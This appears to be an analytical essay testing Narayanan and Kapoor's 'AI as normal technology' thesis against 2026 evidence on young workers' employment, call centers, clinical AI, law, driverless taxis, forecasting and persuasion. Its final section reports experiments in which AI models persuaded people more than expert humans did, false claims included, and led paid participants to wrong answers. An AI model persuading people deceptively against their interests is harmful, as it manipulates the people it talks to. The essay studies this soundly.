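*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that AI is causing job losses. It uses records from ADP, which runs the payroll for one in six American workers. The August 2026 revision, which covers the period up to June 2026, finds no widespread job losses. After ChatGPT's launch, employment grew by about 6 percent in the whole sample and by about 4 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI, according to GPA's *Researchers find no notable AI-related rise in unemployment*.

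People aged 22 to 25 are the exception. Between November 2022 and June 2026, their employment fell by 11 percent in the two most exposed quintiles of jobs and grew by 10 percent in the other three. Relative to where each started, employment in the more exposed jobs ended 19 percent below employment in the less exposed ones. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) emphasize this gap in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*. About half of it comes from growth in less exposed jobs. The gap was 15 percent in the July 2025 data.

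Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap. Firms have mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing the ones they had, and base pay has changed much less than employment. The losses are largest where people tend to use AI to automate tasks, and in jobs that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures. Employment of experienced workers has grown in occupations that depend on skills learned through practice.

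The 19 percent shortfall among young workers in exposed occupations is large for them, but it has little effect on total employment because they hold a small share of the jobs. Young people made up about 8 percent of staff in the Danish workplaces. If the American share is similar, the shortfall amounts to about 1.5 percent of the jobs in exposed occupations.

The totals have since become slightly less reassuring. Richardson's *Canaries Dashboard*, which uses the same payroll data, reports that employment in highly exposed occupations was 0.2 percent lower in June 2026 than a year earlier. The decline is small and may not last.

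A 2026 research note from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab describes two studies with opposite results. Johnston and Makridis find that employment rose in sectors more exposed to AI up to 2024. Tucker finds that exposed industries hired fewer young people immediately after ChatGPT appeared, though some of that decline may have begun earlier.

### Other reasons for weak junior hiring

Rising American interest rates are the main rival explanation. The Federal Reserve began raising them sharply in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's launch, which made firms more cautious about hiring. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026), a study led by Morgan Frank of the University of Pittsburgh, dates the weakening to early 2022. *Closing the AI Hype Gap* (Hamel and Zanini, 2026) reports that nearly half of the 16 percent decline in an earlier version of Brynjolfsson and colleagues'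 paper had already happened by June 2023. Frank and colleagues find it implausible that firms automated hundreds of thousands of jobs within months, and attribute the weakening to interest rates and cuts at big technology companies.

Those cuts partly corrected a hiring spree during the pandemic. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that exposed young workers had already returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022, so the later decline went beyond a correction. The gap remains when they leave out technology firms and adjust for exposure to interest rates and remote work. It also kept widening long after interest rates peaked.

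A hiring slowdown can also hurt young workers more than older ones even if employers cut hiring equally across age groups. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) describes research that raises this possibility. For example, a firm might have 100 staff aged 22 to 25 and 900 older ones. Each year 25 of the young staff turn 26 and 60 of the older staff leave, so the firm hires 25 young people and 35 older ones to stay the same size. If it cuts all hiring by 40 percent, it hires 15 and 21. A year later it has 90 young staff, a fall of 10 percent, and 886 older ones, a fall of less than 2 percent. This could explain the American figures only if hiring slowed more in exposed occupations than elsewhere.

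Offshoring might explain that, because many exposed jobs are office jobs that people can do from another country. Rogelberg reports in *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* that American firms are still moving work abroad. Brynjolfsson and colleagues list no test of this explanation in their summary of the August revision.

The Danish data provide the most direct check on whether AI caused the decline. Young people's share of employment in the exposed occupations fell in Denmark too, by about 0.6 percentage points between October 2022 and December 2024. If AI were the cause, the fall should be larger at workplaces that encourage chatbots. Humlum and Vestergaard find no difference, and their estimates rule out an extra fall of more than a third of a point. About 43 percent of workplaces encourage chatbots, so AI could account for at most 0.43 × 0.33,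 or 0.14 points, less than a quarter of the decline. But a firm that stops hiring juniors because it expects AI to do their work soon would not be counted as an adopter, so the method could miss some of AI's effect.

The decline in junior hiring up to 2023 probably had little to do with AI, but AI is harder to rule out as a cause of the later decline. SIEPR notes that after Brynjolfsson and colleagues added controls for other causes, the decline became notable only in 2024, when the models were better and more firms used them. A general slowdown should have reduced both entry-level and senior job postings, but in the United States entry-level postings fell by 7.5 percent in the year to May 2026 while senior postings rose by 14.7 percent, according to *The Capability Transfer* (2026).

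Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of it began before people widely used generative AI, and it is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. AI has probably contributed to the gap since 2024, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much.

### Call centers

Customer support is on most lists of jobs exposed to AI, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has said that it would be "totally gone" (Sellers, 2026, *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't*). It is a good case for studying AI's effects on a whole occupation because agents answer many similar questions and companies can count how many they resolve.

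The number of call center workers worldwide is 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak, according to *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026), by the workforce data company Revelio Labs. Quarter-end employment fell year over year in each of the latest eight quarters, but in no earlier quarter since 2009. The most recent drop was the steepest. In middle-income countries, call center jobs used to grow in step with other office jobs. Since ChatGPT's launch, they have stalled or declined while other office jobs have kept growing, which makes a general slowdown an unlikely cause.

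Yet in the Philippines, one of the industry's main centers, employment in contact centers and related outsourced office work rose from 1.62 million in 2024 to 1.68 million in 2025, and the industry expects 1.73 million in 2026, according to SunStar's *PH contact centers add 60K jobs amid AI*.

Both reports can be true. If an American company replaces 100 agents in Ohio with 70 in Manila who use AI, the Philippines gains 70 jobs even though the world loses 30. This fits Revelio's finding that the decline began in rich countries. The Philippine figures come from an industry association and include back-office work as well as calls, so they don't measure quite the same thing as Revelio's. They also stop at the end of 2025. Rogelberg's article, from earlier in 2026, describes overseas call center employment as "still skyrocketing", which is harder to reconcile with Revelio's count.

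Revenue in the Philippine outsourcing industry grew by about 7 percent in 2025 and employment by about 4 percent, so revenue per worker rose by roughly 3 percent. The industry has also lowered its 2028 employment target from 2.5 million to at most 2.14 million. In The Straits Times, the economist J.C. Punongbayan argues that the cut is partly a correction of an ambitious target, since the old one required growth of 9.6 percent a year and the new one requires about 4 percent. American proposals to discourage offshoring may also lead clients to delay expansion, regardless of AI.

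Customer service work seems to be changing as Narayanan and Kapoor predict. Cresta, which sells AI for customer service, reports that AI resolves 9 percent of support conversations alone and that people and AI share 76 percent, according to ETV Bharat's *'Press 1 For A Human'* (2026). Human agents get the harder calls, and Indian outsourcing firms are hiring people to supervise AI agents and review their work.

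The workers who leave have done less well than that suggests. In the middle-income countries that Revelio studied, only 10.8 percent of those who leave reach technical support, software or similar roles, where median pay rises by 7 to 13 percent. Half go to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. Many call center workers may have made such moves before ChatGPT too, so these figures alone don't show that AI has made their prospects worse.

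The occupation shrank by 5.3 percent in under three years, or about 2 percent a year. At that rate it would take more than three decades to halve, which matches the timescale of the normal-technology thesis even though the job is one of the most open to automation. But the decline is speeding up, so the average rate may soon be out of date.

### What would count against the thesis

Weak hiring of young people is about equally likely under both views. If AI is a normal technology, firms should still reduce hiring before dismissing people, because that is easier, and juniors do much of the routine work that AI speeds up. If transformation is coming quickly, juniors should suffer first because AI will match their skills before it matches those of experienced workers. The views differ on what happens to experienced workers, and to people after they lose their jobs.

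The journalist Thompson noted, when weighing the evidence for the thesis, that American unemployment was still under 5 percent in May 2026. The table lists results that would be very unlikely if Narayanan and Kapoor are right. The thresholds are judgments, and the last column lists other causes that researchers would need to rule out.

| Measure | Result that would count heavily against the thesis | Other possible causes |
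|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | Above 10 percent for four quarters in a row before the end of 2030, with a rise at least five points larger among the most exposed fifth of workers than among the least exposed | A recession, which would usually hit less exposed jobs such as building as well |
| Experienced workers | By the end of 2029, employment of people over 35 in exposed occupations lags other occupations by 15 percent | Offshoring, or a slump in one industry |
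| Re-employment | Before the end of 2030, most people who lose exposed jobs are out of work a year later or earn at least a fifth less, while other job losers recover as usual | Employers closing offices in places with few other jobs |
| Labor's share of national income | A fall of five percentage points within five years, starting before 2030 | Rising profits in industries that use little AI |

The unemployment threshold is the lower end of Amodei's forecast, which runs to 2030. Reaching the threshold would mean AI had displaced millions of people faster than they could move to new tasks. The distribution of the rise matters more than its size, because an ordinary recession can also cause high unemployment.

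AI could hurt workers without raising unemployment. People might keep their jobs but lose bargaining power because their employers could use AI instead. This would show up in labor's share of income, the part of national income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital. If that share fell from 60 to 55 percent, workers' total pay would have lagged behind output by about 8 percent. If people move to tasks that are still scarce, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, a drop that large should not happen quickly.

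If unemployment stays near 5 percent until the end of 2030, that would refute Amodei's forecast. It would be only moderate evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view, because unemployment could also stay that low with fast AI and strong job creation. The earliest warning should come from the figures for experienced workers, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues update their main results every month.

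## Medicine, law, driving and the response of institutions

The Knight First Amendment Institute essay predicts that slow diffusion will continue to be the norm in high-consequence tasks, and this prediction is easier to check today than its others. Narayanan and Kapoor based it on software that institutions had chosen and installed, such as Epic's sepsis tool. The essay also claimed that, as of April 2025, there were no examples of rapid AI adoption in consequential tasks, even where regulation was absent. Developments in medicine have since made that claim hard to defend.

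### Doctors who signed up on their own

OpenEvidence is a search engine for clinicians. A doctor types a question in ordinary language and gets a summary of the research, with links to papers and guidelines. According to Infobae's *La herramienta de IA que muchos médicos estadounidenses están utilizando* (2026), American doctors can use it for free and can register with only their national provider number, without a hospital's approval.

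Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital examined 271 million questions that 952,008 American clinicians asked OpenEvidence between January 2024 and June 2026. The number of clinicians using it each month rose from 355 to 703,265, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. Anupam Jena, who led the study, contrasts this with electronic health records, which spread slowly until the government stepped in. OpenEvidence supplied the data and employs three of the study's co-authors, but it did not fund the study (TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?*).

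By 2026, about 90 percent of the people who used the system in one month used it again the next. The average user asked 39.5 questions a month, up from 18. That is about two per working day, so using it takes up a small part of a doctor's working hours.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that most tasks are mundane even in high-risk fields. They cite an American Medical Association survey in which a majority of doctors used AI, and note that this included uses such as transcribing dictated notes. About 11 percent of doctors used it to help with diagnosis in 2023 and 12 percent in 2024. Narayanan and Kapoor also list the guardrails that stop doctors from handing decisions over to AI, including malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation.

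The AMA has since repeated the survey. Its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) covers 1,692 doctors and finds that 72 percent use AI for at least one task in their practice, up from 48 percent in 2024. The headline figure of 81 percent also counts doctors who weren't sure which tools their practice offers. Doximity, a professional network for doctors, put AI use among its members at 63 percent in January 2026, up from 47 percent nine months earlier, according to TechTarget's *Survey*.

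| What doctors use AI for (AMA) | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of research and standards of care | 13% | 39% |
| Discharge instructions, care plans, progress notes | 20% | 30% |
| Billing codes, charts, visit notes | 21% | 28% |
| Summaries of a patient's chart | 12% | 28% |
| Draft replies to patients' messages | 9% | 19% |
| Translation | 14% | 18% |
| Help with diagnosis | 12% | 17% |

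The table appears to support Narayanan and Kapoor, since diagnosis is still at the bottom and most of the other rows are paperwork. But the top row, "summaries of research", has tripled, and it probably includes many uses that involve clinical judgment. A doctor who asks OpenEvidence which blood thinner suits a patient with failing kidneys would likely tick that row, although the answer shapes the treatment. In the Harvard study, 51.9 percent of doctors' questions concerned clinical decisions. A third were about treatment and management, and 13.9 percent were about diagnosis. Surgeons asked mostly about matters outside surgery, which suggests that many doctors use the tool for the subjects they know least about.

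Doctors still make the decisions, so the prediction of slow diffusion holds if "high-consequence task" means the decision itself. Whether they check the AI's answers carefully is unknown. Jena says there is little information on how AI use affects patients, and his study didn't measure it. The quality of the answers is disputed. A June 2026 paper in *Nature Medicine* found that general models such as GPT-5.2 could beat specialized clinical tools on several medical benchmarks, and OpenEvidence replied that the benchmarks were unfit for judging such tools (TechTarget's *OpenEvidence adds real-time evidence quality grading to AI*). Clinicians with less than ten years in practice ask the most questions, and they are presumably the least likely to notice a wrong answer.

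Scott Alexander argued in the AI Futures Project's reply that AI would reach doctors without going through hospitals. His point has held up well, and much better data than the survey he cited now support it. The evidence counts modestly against Narayanan and Kapoor, because their essay gives no sign that they expected that a tool for consequential questions could reach most American doctors in two and a half years.

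### Radiology, where AI arrived early

Radiology is the older test. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said medical schools should stop training radiologists because AI would soon read scans better than they could. The Mayo Clinic now uses more than 250 AI models and employs more radiologists than before. In his World Bank slides, Narayanan uses radiology as a case study for his claim that AI automates tasks, not jobs. Radiologists also talk to other doctors, choose which scan to do and carry out procedures. Cheaper or faster reading can also increase the number of scans doctors order.

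The radiology case is good evidence against the idea that a model matching experts at a job's best-known task will soon eliminate the job. It is weaker evidence for slow diffusion, because 250 models at one institution is a lot of AI in a high-consequence field. Most of these tools also do one narrow task, such as measuring an organ, sharpening an image or flagging a scan for early attention, so experience with them does not establish what hospitals would do with a general system that could write the whole report.

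### Prescriptions in Utah

A pilot in Utah is the closest American medicine has come to autonomous AI. Patients with chronic conditions answer questions online, and an AI system from the startup Doctronic checks their history and can renew a prescription that a clinician has already written. The pilot covers 190 common drugs and excludes pain medication, drugs for attention disorders and injections. Under the original terms, doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each drug class, and the AI would then renew alone (Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*). The Food and Drug Administration took no position on the pilot.

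Human review has lasted longer than the announcement suggested. When the state published results for the first five months, doctors were still reviewing every renewal the AI recommended, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Out of every 100 requests, the AI recommended renewing 72 and referred 28 to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91 percent of the recommendations and wanted more information first, such as a lab result, for the other 9 percent (six or seven of the 72). About nine of the 28 referrals were overcautious.

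Those six or seven cases matter most in deciding whether the AI could work without a reviewer, because it would have sent them to the pharmacy. Some would have been harmless, but a rate of one in fifteen would be a poor basis for removing the doctors, and Utah had not done so.

Utah's medical licensing board learned of the pilot agreement only after the launch, and in April it asked for the pilot to be suspended. Michelle Mello of Stanford warned that the contract is unclear about who is responsible for injuries and that vendors could change the tool later with less scrutiny. The AMA distinguishes AI that supports care from the practice of medicine. But by October the state had pilots with four companies, and two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*).

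For now this fits the thesis, since the task is among the easiest in medicine and people have checked the output throughout. If Utah drops the reviews and other states quickly follow, Narayanan and Kapoor would have to explain why the safeguards did not last.

### Why cheaper legal work may not mean cheaper law

Surveys of lawyers are less useful than those of doctors. Alexander's figure of 79 percent comes from a 2024 study of legal professionals, but an American Bar Association survey of lawyers that year found that about 30 percent used AI, up from 11 percent a year earlier. The two surveys disagree too much to establish the level of use, though both show it rising fast. Neither survey separates drafting and research from judgment. In a 2024 Thomson Reuters survey, 42 percent of lawyers expected to spend more time on judgment within five years as AI took over routine tasks.

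*AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) argues that clients may see little benefit even if every lawyer uses AI. Clients want an outcome, such as a favorable settlement. AI makes outputs such as motions and contracts cheaper to produce, but in a dispute the value of one side's output depends on how it compares with the other side's.

The main precedent that Curl and his co-authors cite is discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents. Digital search could have made this cheaper, but lawyers could now wear opponents down by demanding far more documents or burying the useful ones among thousands of others. One association of defense lawyers estimated that the parties produce over a thousand pages for every page shown at trial. Among Fortune 200 companies, average litigation costs in large cases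 rose from $66 million per company in 2000 to $115 million in 2008. Curl and his co-authors admit that the evidence on discovery is limited. The rise in costs during digitization also doesn't show that digitization raised them or stopped them from falling.

They describe two more bottlenecks, licensing rules and the need for people to read what AI produces. In most states, applying the law to a person's particular circumstances without a license may be illegal, and it is unclear whether AI tools do this. One scholar they cite expects AI to multiply the volume of litigation two to five times, and courts can't hire judges at that rate. Some state courts already have so many debt cases that they leave them to assistants.

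Debt collection is also where their argument looks weakest. More than 70 percent of Americans sued over a debt lose because they never respond, though responding is not complicated and many of the suits have no merit. There is no arms race when one side doesn't respond, and a defendant who sends any sensible answer may do much better than one who sends nothing. New York's answer form asks about the doctrine of "laches", which few people know, but a chatbot can explain it in seconds. Licensing rules can frighten a company or charity that offers such help, as they did LegalZoom, which automates legal forms. They do much less to stop individuals from asking a general chatbot, and OpenEvidence also got into hospitals through individual use.

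Arizona and Utah both loosened their rules to let firms outside the usual rules offer legal services. In Arizona, the number of authorized firms grew from 19 to 136 between 2022 and 2025. In Utah, it fell from 39 to 11 over the same period, after the state's supreme court raised the requirements, although the regulator had received only 20 complaints in total. Not all of these firms depend on AI, but the contrast supports the claim that how far a change goes depends more on institutions than on models. Utah could likewise end its experiment with prescriptions rather than expand it.

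### Driverless taxis

"AI as Normal Technology" uses driving as its main example of a long lag. Google began its self-driving project in 2009, and its successor, Waymo, opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Waymo gave about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and reported more than 400,000 a week in six American metropolitan areas in February 2026. No person approves each maneuver, so this is autonomous AI doing a high-consequence task at substantial scale.

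Waymo's safety record is good so far. The company reported 127 million driverless miles and, by its own comparison, about 90 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. It is too early to say much about deaths, because American drivers kill roughly one person per 100 million miles, so one or two deaths would be normal over that distance. Waymo's total is also only about 0.004 percent of the miles Americans drive in a year.

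Most of the two decades went into making the product reliable, through the slow loop of trial and improvement that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Once it was reliable, use grew eightfold in under two years from 2024, even though driving errors can kill. This fits poorly with the unqualified claim that diffusion is slow wherever the stakes are high. It suggests that reliability was the main barrier, and that rules, habits and fear slowed adoption less than one might have expected. If so, how long other fields take depends heavily on whether AI reliability must improve as slowly there as it did in driving, which is the question Cotra pressed.

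The essay also argues that safety has been good for business in the self-driving industry. Waymo was cautious and now leads, while Cruise expanded more aggressively, lost its license and closed. Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had to sell its self-driving unit, and Tesla faced lawsuits and scrutiny. Narayanan and Kapoor think regulators helped a little, mainly through the threat of revoking licenses. Four companies are a small sample, and it was still unclear how Tesla would fare when they wrote, but the pattern is consistent with the idea that markets and regulators can keep an autonomous technology in check.

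### Whether institutions adapt in time

The thesis relies heavily on the expectation that institutions will notice harm and respond, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor oppose drastic restrictions on AI. They say this response would fail if AI were adopted too quickly for regulators to intervene in time. They also explain that it worked for cars because everyone can see whose product failed in a crash, but failed for social media because researchers argue for years about whether a feed is what made people miserable.

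Clinical chatbots are closer to social media in this respect. When the wrong drug harms a patient, the record shows a doctor's decision, and few patients know that their doctor consults an AI. Medical institutions have mostly responded after doctors were already in the habit of using the tools. MaineHealth advises its doctors not to enter details that identify patients. NYU Langone formally integrated OpenEvidence when its clinicians were already using it, according to Avvenire's *Tutte i nodi di OpenEvidence* (2026). In November 2026 the American College of Physicians agreed to license its guidelines to OpenEvidence (ACP and OpenEvidence, 2026). These steps are sensible, but they mostly improve the tool or make its use official without checking how it affects patients.

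Legislatures are slower still. The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024. Its strict requirements were due to apply from August 2026 for high-risk uses such as hiring, and from August 2027 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 for most uses and August 2028 for regulated products. The rules could then take effect more than three years after the Act became law, too slowly to keep up with a tool that gained 700,000 users in thirty months. Narayanan and Kapoor might welcome the extra time, because they warned that early rules might classify uses badly, for instance by calling all of insurance high-risk when the work ranges from automated decisions to scanning forms. But their essay also counted the Act among the speed limits on AI adoption, and that limit looks less firm if lawmakers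 postpone it under pressure.

The AI Act may still have had some effect. Avvenire reports that OpenEvidence left the European Union and Britain in 2026 and blamed the Act. Britain isn't bound by it, however. If doctors in Europe turn to general chatbots instead, the law will have changed which AI they use more than whether they use AI.

Smaller institutions have moved much faster. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, changed its rules within a single yearly cycle. Its 2027 program committee, worried that AI lets people write papers on important problems without understanding them, limited authors to five submissions each, made the submissions public under their authors' names and required a video in which an author explains the work. In November 2026 the public list still showed 1,665 submissions, about double the roughly 800 received in each of the previous two years,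 while the number of reviewers had not doubled. The rules may keep out careless work, but they have not removed the kind of bottleneck that Curl and his co-authors expect in the courts.

The emergency over PHP, the programming language behind an estimated 70 percent of websites, left even less time to respond. On 21 October 2026 its maintainers released urgent fixes for two critical flaws that security researchers had found with the help of AI models. News of the flaws had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would strike before websites could install the fixes. Organizations including the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites. Five days later, according to SC Media UK, attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass attacks.

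Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly claim this as a success. Defenders used AI to find the flaws first, and existing procedures were enough to get them fixed. But this was an easier case than most, because programmers have practiced emergency patching for decades, anyone can copy a fix, and the harm would have been obvious at once. A medical board has none of these advantages. The episode is good evidence that institutions with rehearsed procedures can respond within days, but we can learn little from it about institutions that would have to invent a procedure first.

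### Signs that the prediction has failed

More use of AI by doctors and lawyers would no longer do much to distinguish the two views, because both are now consistent with nearly all of them consulting it. The prediction about high-consequence tasks fails if people stop making the decisions. In medicine, a clear sign would be AI starting or changing treatment, beyond renewals, with no clinician reviewing individual cases, in ten or more American states by the end of 2029, less than four years after Utah's first experiment. AI would have to make a substantial share of such decisions in those states, say a tenth, because a few pilots would prove little.

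A similar test for courts would be whether a state lets AI decide contested cases with no judge involved. Private arbitration by AI would not count when both sides freely choose it, since Curl and his co-authors already see advantages in offering that. For driving, further growth at Waymo is weak evidence, because the company has had two decades to develop its service. It would be much stronger evidence if a newcomer that trained mostly in simulation went from nothing to a safe driverless service in many cities within three or four years.

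Failure by institutions is harder to define in advance, and a single case wouldn't be enough to count against the thesis. Narayanan and Kapoor already accept that regulators were slow to respond to social media, and they treat this as part of the normal history of technology. The same failure in several fields whose rules are supposed to be strict would damage the thesis. Suppose that by 2030 investigators had traced serious harm to unchecked AI decisions in hospitals, insurance and policing, and that two years after each finding the regulators, insurers and professional bodies involved had changed nothing. The guardrails that the thesis relies on would then have existed formally but not worked in practice.

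## Predictions about what AI can do: forecasting, persuasion, discovery and errands

Most of Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions concern how fast people will put AI to use. Two concern what AI will be able to do, and these could prove wrong even if institutions such as hospitals and courts change slowly. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when the humans work in teams with simple automated tools. They predict the same about persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

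*AI as Normal Technology* begins its argument with chess, where machines win because the game rewards fast calculation. It concedes that a person teamed with a chess program can hardly do better than follow its moves. In its view, few real-world tasks are like this. It argues that forecasting and persuasion have a high *irreducible error*, meaning error that nobody can avoid because events are partly random, and that trained people already come close to that minimum.

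An invented example shows how this could be true. Suppose that, given all the available information, a candidate has a 70 percent chance of winning. The Brier score, a common way to grade forecasts, is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, so lower is better. A perfect forecaster would say 70 percent and expect a score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Someone who said 60 percent would expect 0.7 × 0.4² + 0.3 × 0.6² = 0.22. Being ten points off adds only 0.01 to the expected score, and it would take more than 300 such questions for the better forecaster's lead to be twice the size of the usual effect of luck.

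Scott Alexander objected that evolution had no reason to bring human forecasting anywhere near the best possible. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that they mean the ability of people who can train and use tools, including AI, rather than biological ability. Better polling also lowers the minimum possible error. Advances in AI will therefore often improve the forecasts of people as well as those of AI systems.

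That reply creates a problem, because people who may use the best AI forecaster can copy its answers and never lose to it by much. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026) describes an experiment in which some people with access to a language model became "Automators", who adopted the model's answer with little reasoning of their own. A team of Automators would match the AI without adding anything. The essay's original wording, "simple automated tools", gives a fairer test, because it lets people use a spreadsheet or a polling average but not a rival AI forecaster.

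### Professionals against bots

The forecasting site Metaculus runs contests between its professional forecasters and bots, which are programs that use language models to research a question and give a probability. In the spring 2026 round, Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots and compared the two groups on 99 questions. It combined the forecasts of ten professionals into one team forecast, and did the same for the ten bots that had done best on other questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores for every season, where a score of zero means that the teams did equally well.

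| Season | Bot team's average score per question | Professionals clearly ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The professionals' lead over the bots shrank from 20 points to almost nothing in a year, and the summer result is a statistical tie. The best individuals still have an edge. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

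The Metaculus Cup is a forecasting contest open to humans and machines, and it has about fifty questions a season. Humans took the top two places in the spring and an AI came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. On 5 September 2026, AIs came first, second and fifth, the first time a machine had won, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. One man in Texas built the winning bot in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. However, luck matters a lot with only about fifty questions, and the human entrants were not necessarily the best in the world.

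A third comparison uses *superforecasters*, people with exceptional records in past tournaments. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. One system, from the startup Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction platforms, which no AI had done before. The institute claims only parity. It last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to extrapolate their scores. It planned to collect new predictions in autumn 2026.

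Good Judgment, the superforecasters' own company, argues in *Not So Fast* that the 2024 baseline came from individuals working largely alone. Superforecasters normally discuss questions and revise their answers, and teams that do so are more accurate. The company has an obvious interest in the answer. It also notes that an earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had seen, so some systems may mostly repeat what human bettors think.

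Narayanan and Kapoor singled out trained teams that argue a question through, and neither contest has tested AI against one. Metaculus's "team" only combines ten separate forecasts. The questions were not mainly geopolitical either, and one asked how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter.

Read literally, the forecasting prediction has held, because AI has caught up with trained people but has not meaningfully outperformed them. oliviahelens listed the forecasting and persuasion predictions as already falsified or soon to be, but it is too early to call the forecasting prediction falsified.

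The reasoning behind the prediction looks weaker than it did in 2025. If trained people's forecasts are already close to the lowest error possible, AI should level off at about their accuracy, but one season at parity can't show whether it will. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI firm Preseen, attributes the machines' advantage to how much research they can do. An AI can do in half an hour what would take the forecaster a week, and for one question Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. This is an advantage of speed, which Narayanan and Kapoor expected to matter little in forecasting.

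Metaculus (2026) projected in February that AI could outperform its professional forecasters by mid-2027. The prediction in "AI as Normal Technology" would be false if bots beat professionals by ten points or more in two consecutive seasons on questions about elections, wars and diplomacy. The professionals would have to be free to confer and to use ordinary software. Ten points is half the lead the professionals held in 2025. A lead of one or two points would be inconclusive.

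Even a clear win for AI over human forecasters would be weak evidence of how fast institutions change. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, whereas the startup FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. At equal accuracy, the lower price alone should spread forecasting widely. Hedge funds have been the quickest buyers so far, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, because they can profit immediately from a better probability. To benefit, a ministry would first have to let a probability change its decision. AI also still seems weaker on the questions ministries care about most, such as what would happen if they adopted a policy. Forecasting researchers who spoke to Astral Codex Ten for *The AI Forecasting Agenda* in late 2026 thought it was still worse than top superforecasters on such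 questions.

### Opinions, money and self-interest

AI is now better than experts at changing people's opinions, at least in typed conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, asked British participants to rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a chat with a human or AI persuader. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments did better than the AI's average.

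The AI's advantage came from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write at human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had since had eight hours of coaching. That tie gives some support to Narayanan and Kapoor, who had said it was unclear how much to allow for minor human limits such as patience. But people who use AI to persuade others don't have to slow it down. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones. Among participants whom the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had disappeared.

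The prediction is about getting people to act against their own interest, which none of this evidence tests. The essay criticizes some earlier safety tests because the person persuaded gave up nothing, and others because a £20 bonus went to charity, which people often give to voluntarily. The last experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues has the same weakness. Participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a fundraiser from a firm that had worked for the charity. The AI raised donations by about 21 pence per person and the fundraisers by about 7 pence. Participants gave up real money, but few people would regret such a donation.

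The closest test is an older study, *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025). It paid people to answer ten quiz questions correctly while a persuader, human or AI, argued for one of two answers. The human persuaders earned money when they succeeded. On a random half of the questions the persuader had to argue for the wrong answer, so anyone who gave in was likely to lose money. People working alone got 70.2 percent right. Accuracy fell to 62.4 percent when a human argued for the wrong answer and to 55.1 percent when Claude 3.5 Sonnet did.

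These people gave up money, but they believed they were choosing the right answer. If the prediction covers only people who know they are harming themselves, the experiment doesn't test it. But that definition would exclude deception, such as investment scams whose victims also expect to gain, and so would leave out much of the harm that makes the prediction important. If deception counts, a model that is now obsolete was already better than paid humans in early 2025 at persuading people to act against their own interest.

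The human persuaders in that experiment were ordinary online workers, however, and the prediction is about trained people. The AI's edge also shrank by about one point per question, from about 13 points on the first to about 4 on the tenth. The decline came from the questions on which the AI argued for the wrong answer, and people who confidently saw through it once complied less afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this kind of adaptation, but it protects people only from a persuader they have already met, and a scammer can move on to new targets.

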